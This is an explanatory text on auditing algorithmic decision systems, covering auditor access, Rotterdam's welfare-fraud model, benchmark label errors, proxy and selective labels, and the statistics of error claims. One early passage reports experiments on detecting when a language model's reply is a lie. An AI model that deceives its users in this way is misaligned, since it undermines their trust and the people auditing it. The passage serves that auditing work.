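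Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model tailors its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples and look for signs of tailoring. With white-box access, they can train a classifier to read from the model's internal state whether the user has said they are conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, this is stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers in that way, though a better classifier might still succeed. Without further assumptions, no finite number of good outputs can prove that a failure never happens, although one bad output is enough to prove that it does. White-box methods cannot fully prove the absence of a failure in large models either, since Casper and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to analyse such models thoroughly.

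Companies object that deeper access could leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run white-box tests through an interface that prevents them from copying the model, or work at the company's premises under confidentiality agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

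Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should get. Only access to the trained model provides evidence about the particular system that people will use, and black-box access provides it while revealing the least about how the system works. Auditors can also reuse the same test when the developer changes the model's architecture. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient, particularly for questions about intentions, so they are closer to Casper and colleagues than the title of that paper suggests. But they overstate their case when they write that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, because a provider may give auditors different answers from those it gives customers.

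The dispute is easier to settle for one type of claim at a time. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the networks' size, how much of a model they could see and how many queries they could make. In one experiment, the networks estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions for simple classifiers with five input features. Seeing more of the classifier's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was large enough to use them. The classifiers were tiny and the data artificial, so these figures may not apply to the city's tool, but the explanation should. The gap is between average outputs, so an auditor who can see enough outputs gains little by looking inside the model.

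The results were different when the networks had to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. Goyal and colleagues measured success on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor with 3,000 examples but no access to internals scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 scored by an auditor with 100 examples and access to one internal layer. Internals were less useful for kinds of lies the auditor had not seen in training. On those, the average with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some lies more access made the results worse.

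An auditor with little money could also have the model's owner run most of the evaluations. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol in which the owner evaluates a number of cases proportional to 1/g², where g is the gap the check has to detect, and the auditor checks a number proportional to 1/g. For a gap of 0.01, ignoring constants, the owner evaluates 10,000 cases and the auditor checks 100.

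### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

One investigation obtained nearly every kind of access to a machine learning model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam built with the consulting company Accenture. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. The model turned 315 facts about a person into a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Some received home visits, and some lost their benefits over small errors.

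The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent almost two years requesting materials from governments across Europe. Rotterdam was the only city, among dozens contacted, to hand over its code, documents and finished model. It withheld the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead. But the source code of the web page containing the charts turned out to include the actual records, without names. The journalists decided to use the records in their analysis and delete them after publication.

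The documents showed that, in the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. In a random sample, investigators had found some violation, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases. If the 50% refers to the share of investigations that find something, using the model would raise that share from 21% to a little under a third. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance graph for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh if that reading is right. Whether the gain was large enough to justify searching people's homes depends on the standard applied, which can't be derived from either figure.

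The code showed that Rotterdam had built the model from 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each. It also contained a script for checking whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The journalists could not have learned from the model's outputs that the city had considered this problem. They still could not tell from the code alone whether anyone had run the script, so they asked the city, which confirmed that it had not used it.

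Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative file of that size would have had about 880. The data could not show whether this affected anyone's score. The city's documents listed age as by far the most important variable, and tests of the model showed that younger people got higher scores. None of these sources would have been enough alone, but together they suggest that the model scored young recipients harshly on the basis of very few examples.

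With the model file, the journalists could alter the records and score them again to measure how much each fact mattered. In the original records, women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's. When the journalists changed only the recorded gender, the difference grew to almost 0.02, so other features must have partly hidden the effect. Parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7, but this fell to 1.09 when the journalists made everyone a parent of one child, so most of the difference came from other facts associated with parenthood. People with poor Dutch were flagged more than twice as often as otherwise identical people with good Dutch. The journalists used more than 130 rules from the code and data to avoid impossible combinations, but some of the altered records may still describe very unusual people, such as someone over 60 with a young child.

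The journalists did not get the labels, which recorded whether investigators had found fraud in each case, so they could show that the model gave women higher scores but not that it wrongly flagged women more often. In the invented city, the tool flags group A three times as often as group B, and its flags are equally precise in both groups. Without labels, the journalists could not rule out a similar pattern in Rotterdam. Even with labels, they would have needed to know which people the city had picked at random, since it had chosen others because of anonymous tips or investigations of particular groups.

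The complaint about language does not depend on the missing labels. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. By that standard, the list of variables and the model file are strong evidence, whatever the error rates were. Rotterdam later agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, and said it had suspended the model after its own assessments found bias it could not remove. The public learned the details only through an independent investigation.

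### Pooling the results of several auditors

Most independent auditors will never get what Rotterdam handed over, and each may have only a few unrepresentative cases to test. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* that such auditors work together without a central organiser. Each participant, such as a hospital, employer or charity, sends its own cases to the system. To keep the records private, it shares only how many people from each group it tested and how many of them the system flagged. The participants add up these counts and calculate the gap in flagging rates between groups from the totals.

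Suppose two charities test the city's tool with their clients' applications.

| | Group A flagged | Group B flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First charity | 28 of 80 (35%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 5 points |
| Second charity | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 5 points |
| Combined counts | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20 points |

Each charity finds a gap of 5 points, and averaging their results also gives 5 points. Combining their counts gives 20 points, the tool's actual gap across all applications. The charities miss most of this gap because the tool often flags the first charity's clients, most of whom belong to group A. The smaller gap is still useful because it suggests that much of the difference is related to whatever distinguishes the two charities' clients.

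Biswas and colleagues simulated 20 honest auditors who tested a language model that labels comments as toxic. When the auditors had similar comments, 90% of their individual estimates fell within a range of 0.14, on a scale from −1 to 1. When their comments differed greatly, that range grew to 1.81, and many auditors saw a gap in the wrong direction. Adding up the auditors' counts solves this problem if everyone is honest. De Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, found that collaboration generally made audits more accurate, but that extensive coordination of queries often made them less accurate as more auditors joined.

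Pooling is vulnerable to false reports because nobody can check a count without seeing the cases behind it. In a simple version of the scheme, two dishonest participants among 22 were enough to make a clearly unfair model look fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore have the auditors report in rounds and compare each new report with the same auditor's earlier ones. A report that differs from them by S standard deviations gets a weight of 1/(1 + S)², so one that is three standard deviations away gets a weight of one sixteenth. Comparing reports with the majority instead would penalise an honest charity whose clients are unusual.

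In tests with 20 honest participants and 1 to 19 dishonest ones, an unfair model passed as fair in 97% of audits without this defence and in 3% with it. Most of the remaining failures involved a model that was only slightly unfair. The tests assumed that the dishonest participants did not coordinate. Every model tested was unfair, so the results don't show how often a fair model would fail the audit. Other proposals use "decentralised" differently. *TRUST* (2026), for example, splits a model's reasoning into parts for different auditors to verify.

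### Matching the claim to the access

The table gives the least access that could settle each claim about the city's tool, provided the auditors have enough suitable cases.

| Claim | Least access that could settle it |
|---|---|
| The tool was wrong about this applicant | The output for that application, and the ground truth |
| It flags group A more often than group B | Outputs for representative applications from both groups |
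| It wrongly flags sound applications more often in group A | The same outputs, and the ground truth |
| Changing one recorded feature changes the result | Black-box access with inputs the auditor chooses |
| A different threshold would have met the contract | Scores, and the ground truth |
| It flags the right people for the wrong reason | The model and its weights; chosen inputs may give strong evidence |
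| It never fails in a certain way | The model and its weights, and for a large model perhaps no access is enough |
| The training sample left out a kind of applicant | Training data |
| The engineers optimised the wrong quantity | Training code or documents describing it |
| The city knew about a fault and ignored it | Internal documents and staff |

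## Checking the labels against which errors are counted

Several of the claims the charity might make about the city's tool have to be checked against the ground truth, but the city can only hand over its caseworkers' labels. A wrong label can make a correct output look like an error. It can also hide a real error, if the caseworker and the tool made the same mistake.

Wrong labels distort the error count more when the system is more accurate. The tool is right about 1,680 of the 2,000 applications and wrong about 320. If caseworkers record the wrong label for 5% of applications, whether the tool is right or wrong, 84 of its right decisions look wrong and 16 of its wrong ones look right. The charity then counts 388 errors, of which 84 (22%) are the caseworkers' mistakes. A more accurate tool that was wrong about only 40 applications would seem to make 136 errors, of which 98 (72%) would be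 the caseworkers'.

### Wrong labels

Rechecking every label is usually too expensive, so auditors start with the labels that conflict with a model's predictions. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. For each example, a model that had not trained on it assigned a probability to every possible label. They used these probabilities to estimate how often labellers had recorded one category as another, and so how many labels were wrong. They then flagged that many examples, starting with those whose recorded label was least probable compared with the most probable alternative. Five online workers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where only a random sample was reviewed. A label counted as wrong if fewer than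 three of the five agreed with it.

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the suspected errors. At least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a set of quick drawings. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they found 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000.

This method misses any wrong label that matches the model's prediction. Northcutt and his co-authors therefore had experts examine a random sample of ImageNet pictures with disputed and undisputed labels. The experts found a problem with 41% of the disputed labels and 16% of the undisputed ones. Because 89% of the pictures had undisputed labels, this raised the estimate for the whole collection from 6% to about 20%. But in more than half of the cases where the experts found a problem with an undisputed label, they thought both the recorded label and an alternative fitted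 the picture. They preferred a different label for only 3.2% of the undisputed pictures.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on only the pictures whose labels were corrected, the model that had ranked first by the original labels fell to 29th, and the one that had ranked last came first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the labellers' habitual mistakes. The way these pictures were selected may also explain part of the reversal, because the proposed corrections came from a model called ResNet-50, which gave an advantage to models with similar predictions.

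Benchmarks for language models have similar faults, although their "labels" may be whole programs. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, a model reads a description of a problem in real software and tries to fix it, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not part of the described task.

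The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full set, which includes 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit. The company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its endorsement, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent check of the whole benchmark, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

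Most of a strong model's apparent errors can come from the benchmark. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors to flawed questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. For example, a grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer wrote the same value as √6P/18. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026), an AI model judged that nearly half of the answers counted as another model's errors on a set of questions about images were acceptable.

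Reviewing only the failures can make a system look better than it is. For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts. From one of these, they removed 86 of 202 questions as defective, and the model's score rose from 47% to 79%. Removing 86 failed questions could raise a score of 47% to as much as 82% even if none were defective. The gain is therefore only as reliable as the experts' judgement of those 86, and nobody checked whether faulty answer keys had also led the grader to accept wrong answers on other questions. Their result for a condensed matter physics benchmark is stronger evidence, because experts reviewed all 50 questions regardless of the model's answers. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and the score rose from 61% to 87%.

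Using several models to choose the questions helps only partly. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an audit of Arabic benchmarks that covered every question at least one strong model had failed, which still leaves out those that all of them passed. *From Small to Large* (2026) used a better design for medical questions, mixing 552 that the models had disagreed about or all missed with 60 chosen at random from those that all of them had answered correctly. The AI model that reviewed the questions was not shown which group each came from or how the other models had answered. Removing the 125 questions it judged faulty raised every model's accuracy by only two to three points and barely changed their ranking.

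AI reviewers make it possible to check far more labels, but their findings also need checking. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI reviewer on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major flaws in 25.7% of them. In a separate test, it found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of one benchmark had independently decided to fix. Only 58% of its findings there matched the maintainers' list, although that list was incomplete. The 25.7% therefore counts tasks with suspected flaws, and the true share could be higher or lower. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that 81% of the questions his method flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of those it did not flag.

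An audit can also fail because of a simple programming mistake. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a test that was supposed to change the format of multiple-choice questions. The program that built the final prompts left out the changes, so the models received the original questions.

A few wrong labels won't overturn a large difference, but *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) points out that they can decide the order when the leading systems are within a point of each other. For the city's tool, the charity could list the applications where the tool's score contradicts the caseworker's label, add a random sample of the rest, and shuffle the two sets together. Two caseworkers who see neither the score nor the old label could then review them all. The charity should report results for the two sets separately, since the listed cases will contain a higher share of wrong labels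 than the file as a whole.

### Proxy labels

A label can be accurate and still record the wrong thing. Many American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Its manufacturer trained it on insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, without using race as a feature. The hospital they studied automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

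The researchers had the scores, costs, diagnoses and test results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They asked whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same average outcome. This is calibration by group, with an average in place of a share. In symbols, the condition is E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White], where R is the score and Y the outcome. The answer depended on which outcome they used.

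| Outcome | Patients compared | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year | Median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year | Top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | Score at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score looks accurate when checked against patients' costs, but checking it against their illness shows that it ranks Black patients too low, since they have to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a score that predicts cost accurately will place them below White patients who are equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues mention possible reasons for the lower costs, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.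 Rechecking the cost figures would not have exposed the problem, because they were correct.

To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

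The researchers also trained new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. Among patients with scores in the top 3%, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients: its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the original bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. A new label that combined cost and health then reduced the bias by 86%, though Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* puts the reduction at 84%.

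The score worked as a predictor of cost but failed at its stated goal of finding people with complex health needs. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count would understate how much sicker they are. Blood pressure readings and blood tests, which depend less on a diagnosis, also showed that Black patients were less healthy at the same score. None of these measures shows who would benefit most from the programme, so the hospital had to assume that the sickest patients would.

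Auditors can check a proxy label by finding a second measure that is closer to the real concept and comparing the groups on it at the same score. This may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records, to test a method for choosing among possible labels in this case. Suppose the city had trained its tool to predict who later repays benefits, because the finance office already had those figures. People who don't know how to appeal may repay more often, so the tool could learn to flag them even if their applications were sound. The charity could test this by asking caseworkers to review applications with similar scores from both groups and comparing how many are faulty.

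### Selective labels

The tables for the city's tool assume that someone has checked all 2,000 applications. In practice, caseworkers investigate only the 400 that the tool flags. They find 240 faulty and 160 sound, so the city knows that precision is 60% but knows nothing about the other 1,600. If its file records them as sound by default, the tool appears to have missed nothing. The false negative rate could be anywhere from 0%, if all 1,600 are sound, to 87%, if all are faulty. Retraining the tool on this file would make matters worse, because it would learn to classify the faulty applications it missed as sound.

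The city can fill this gap by investigating a random sample of 200 of the 1,600 unflagged applications. Suppose caseworkers find 20 faulty ones, or 10%. This implies about 160 misses among all 1,600. The standard error of the share is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, and 1.96 times that gives a 95% range of 5.8% to 14.2%, or roughly 93 to 227 misses.

| Misses among the unflagged applications | Faulty applications in total | Share the tool found |
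|---|---|---|
| 93 | 333 | 72% |
| 160 | 400 | 60% |
| 227 | 467 | 51% |

The sample is small but large enough to judge whether the tool meets the contract, which requires it to find at least half of the faulty applications. The tool does so throughout this range.

If caseworkers choose the 200 applications themselves, they may pick ones that look odd, which would bias the estimate. They also shouldn't know which applications the tool flagged, because they might search those more thoroughly. Applicants who don't reply need a follow-up, since people with faulty applications may be less likely to answer. To compare groups, the city could draw 100 of the 700 unflagged applications in group A and 100 of the 900 in group B. If 17 were faulty in group A and 4 in group B, it would multiply by 7 and 9 to estimate 119 and 36 misses.

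Random checks also burden people whom nobody suspects, some of whom may wait longer for their money. But without the checks, the city cannot tell whether the tool misses few faulty applications or most of them.

### Unknown group membership

Comparing groups also requires a label for each person's group, and often nobody has recorded one. In the United States, for example, lenders may not collect race or ethnicity for most loans other than mortgages. Auditors often estimate race or ethnicity with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines how common a surname is in each group with the make-up of the person's neighbourhood to give a probability for each group. The US consumer finance regulator used BISG in an analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class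 Using Data Combination*).

Suppose the charity doesn't know which applicants belong to group A. It knows only the group's share of applicants in each district (80% in the north of the city and 20% in the south) and how many people the tool flags in each.

| District | Group A flagged (unknown to the charity) | Group B flagged (unknown to the charity) | All flagged (known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 280 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 340 of 1,000 |
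| South | 20 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 60 of 1,000 |

The tool flags 30% of group A and 10% of group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the charity assumes everyone in the north is in group A and everyone in the south is in group B, it gets 34% and 6%, a gap of 28 points. This assumption exaggerates the gap because the tool flags people in the north more often, whichever group they are in.

The charity could use the probabilities as weights instead, counting each person in the north as 0.8 of a member of group A and 0.2 of a member of group B, and the reverse in the south. This gives flagging rates of 28.4% and 11.6%, a gap of 16.8 points. Now the estimate is too small, because this method is accurate only if the tool flags both groups at the same rate within a district, and it flags group A 5 points more often in each district.

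Mistakes in assigning people to groups shrink the measured gap if they are unrelated to the tool's decisions. If the charity guessed groups from names and put a random fifth of each group in the other one, it would find rates of 26% and 14%, a gap of only 12 points. The same can happen when auditors guess sex from first names. But if the names they misread are more common in districts where the tool flags many people, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

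The known figures are consistent with a very wide range of true gaps. Only 200 people in the north belong to group B, so group A received at least 140 of the 340 flags there. It could have received all 400 flags in the city. The tool could therefore flag group A anywhere from 12 percentage points less often than group B to 40 points more often. Kallus and colleagues prove that gaps of this kind, including gaps in error rates, are generally impossible to determine from such data without very strong assumptions. They recommend reporting the whole range, which narrows when the clues to group membership are more informative. They also cite studies of mortgage data in which using estimated race tended to overstate the gap.

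In *De-Biasing the Bias*, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) describe how to check whether errors in the group probabilities could account for a gap in error rates. The distortion in the false negative rate depends on the average error in these probabilities among the faulty applications that the tool misses and among those it catches. An auditor who cannot observe these two averages can recalculate the rates using a range of plausible values for each. If the gap persists for all of them, the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact values. The charity could narrow the range by asking a random sample of applicants which group they belong to. Wastvedt and colleagues treat people's own answers as the best evidence, but warn that the missing answers are often not random.

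### Construct validity

A measure has construct validity if it captures the concept it is named after. The idea comes from the social sciences, where researchers measure things they cannot observe directly, and Jacobs and Wallach applied it to fairness in machine learning. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) closely follow Jacobs and Wallach's criteria to test measures of bias in language technology. One criterion is face validity, which means that the results look plausible. Another is predictive validity, which means that the measure predicts something it should. Some earlier measures of gender bias in the numerical representations of words failed this test because they correlated negatively, or not at all, with trends in men's and women's employment.

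A trustworthy measure must also be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree. If two of the city's caseworkers often disagree about whether the same application is faulty, the label is unreliable, and an error count based on it depends partly on who checked the applications. High agreement wouldn't prove validity, since both caseworkers might be following the same mistaken instructions. Bommasani and Liang add that any measure of bias needs a stated reference, such as the ideal distribution in BRIO.

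For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had software maintainers review code changes that had passed the tests in the SWE-bench benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. Passing the tests is therefore a poor measure of whether a change is good enough to use, although the sample was limited to four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve software projects. OpenAI had found that some of the tests reject correct solutions, so the benchmark can understate as well as overstate what a model can do.

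Correcting the labels does not guarantee validity either. After their corrections, Ansari and colleagues found that the best models could answer most of the physics questions. They also tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents had not fully solved any. A high score on questions with known answers is good evidence of skill at such questions, but weaker evidence of the ability to do research.

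The city's label has a similar weakness, because caseworkers use "faulty" for missing documents and arithmetic slips as well as deliberate lies. Even if every label were right, flagging an applicant who forgot to attach a rent receipt would count as a correct detection. The tool's error rates would therefore measure how well it finds faulty applications, and the city could not use them to claim that the tool detects fraud.

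## How many cases an error claim needs

Suppose the charity has the correct label for all 2,000 applications. The tool wrongly flagged 17.1% of the sound applications in group A and 4.4% of those in group B, a gap of 12.7 percentage points. These figures are exact for the 2,000 decisions. But the charity probably wants to say how the tool treats the two groups in general, including people who apply next month. A different 2,000 applications would have given slightly different figures, a variation statisticians call sampling error.

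### The margin around a gap

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For the gap between two rates, the usual approximation is

(p_A − p_B) ± 1.96 × √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B)

where p is the false positive rate in each group and n the number of cases behind it. Here n_A is 700 and n_B is 900, because only sound applications can be false positives. The square root comes to 1.6 points and the margin to 3.1, so the interval runs from 9.6 to 15.8 points.

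With a tenth of the data, the charity might find 12 wrong flags among 70 sound applications in group A and 4 among 90 in group B. The rates and the gap are the same as before, but the margin is 9.8 points and the interval runs from about 3 to 22 points. The charity could still say that the tool wrongly flags group A at a higher rate, but not whether the difference is small or large. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

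The formula assumes that the cases are a random sample and independent of each other. If one adviser completed ten applications in the same way, they provide less information than ten unrelated ones. The margin also doesn't account for wrong labels or applicants who never replied, and a larger sample doesn't reduce those problems.

An auditor should work out the sample size before collecting anything. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists, and auditors often aim for 80%. For a test at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is

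n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. To detect false positive rates of 10% and 15%, the charity needs about 680 sound applications in each group. It can't select sound applications in advance, so it would have to get about 980 applications checked in group A, where 70% are sound, and 760 in group B, where 90% are. For rates of 10% and 12.5%, the requirement rises to about 2,500 sound applications per group.

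### Finding no gap and showing that there is none

Suppose the charity can check only 100 sound applications per group. If the true rates are 10% and 15%, the audit has about 19% power, so it would miss the gap four times in five. A typical result would be 10 wrong flags in one group and 15 in the other, with an interval for the gap from −4 to 14 points. The city could truthfully announce that the audit "found no significant gap", even though the data are as compatible with a gap of 10 points as with no gap.

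To show that a gap is small, an auditor has to assume it is large until the data rule that out. Suppose the city has promised to keep the gap within 5 points. The charity can report a violation if the whole interval lies above 5, and it can certify compliance if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive. By this rule, the full data show a violation. The smaller sample doesn't, because its interval excludes zero but still includes gaps of 3 or 4 points, which the promise allows. Certifying compliance also takes a lot of data. If the tool wrongly flagged exactly 10% of sound applications in both groups, the charity would need about 760 sound applications in each group for an 80% chance of certifying it.

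Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, recommend a similar rule for violations and prefer reporting the uncertainty to a bare pass or fail. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, use "certification" differently. Their procedure, ELFA, certifies a tool as fair whenever the interval includes zero. The tool would therefore get a certificate based on the charity's 100 applications per group, and a certificate is easier to get when the auditor checks fewer cases. The paper also describes a test that starts by assuming a gap is at least as large as some tolerance, which is much closer to what a certificate needs.

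### When no failures turn up

The formula for the margin does not work when an auditor finds no failures, because a rate of zero gives a margin of zero. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on early medical trials, uses an exact method instead. If each case fails independently with probability p, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 cases, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is approximately −3.

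If the charity checks 60 sound applications from self-employed people and finds that the tool flagged none of them, the bound is 3/60, or 5%. The tool could still be flagging sound applications from self-employed people as often as it flags those in group B.

Doctors use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody has seen yet. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, because they will also count zero cases of a harm they had no means of noticing. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also works for subgroups, but n is then the size of the subgroup. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a certain side effect, the bound is 0.1%. If only 150 of them were over 80, the bound for that age group is 2%.

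Claims of very high reliability need large samples. A vendor who says that fewer than one output in 10,000 is wrong needs to check 30,000 outputs without finding an error, or about 47,000 if one is wrong. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

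That is the best case. Once failures occur, the count x has a standard error of about √x, so estimating the failure rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, failures. At the death rate for human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

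### Waymo's 271 million miles

Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Waymo has published an analysis of 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compared its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

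| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row implies about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. An exact 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99%, which is too large to be due to chance.

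Waymo's figures for individual cities are harder to interpret. It had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and it reports this as a 100% reduction in each city. The rule of three gives a more informative comparison.

| Area | Million miles | Upper bound (3/n), per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
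| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles result is strong evidence. The Austin result is borderline, because Waymo uses two-sided intervals, which replace the 3 with 3.7 and move the bound to just above the benchmark. In Atlanta, we would expect average human drivers to have about two such crashes over 8.6 million miles, and to have none about 15% of the time.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in these areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The analysis therefore shows the effect of replacing average driving with Waymo's cars, but not whether the cars drive better than a careful person. Waymo explains that it can't calculate a crash rate for careful drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

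Waymo took the human crashes from police records and left out freeways. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but could not adjust for the time of day. It also counted vehicles in crashes instead of crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. The miles of both drivers are in the denominator, so counting the collision once would make Waymo look worse than it is. For injury crashes, Waymo raised the human figure to allow for the 32% that drivers are thought not to report. Without this correction, the reduction would be about three quarters instead of 82%. The confidence intervals don't cover the uncertainty in the correction. They also don't show whether the newest software performs as well as earlier versions, since the analysis combines all of them.

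An independent check also found a large reduction. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in driverless operation, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. With √64 as the standard error of that count, the reduction is between roughly 60% and 75%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. The choice of which crashes to keep probably matters more than the sampling error, because the researchers judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes across all the companies studied were likely to have been reported to the police.

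This evidence doesn't settle Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. Waymo's total is now close to their 275 million miles, but that number assumes no deaths, and their benchmark covers all American roads. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

### Searching through many groups

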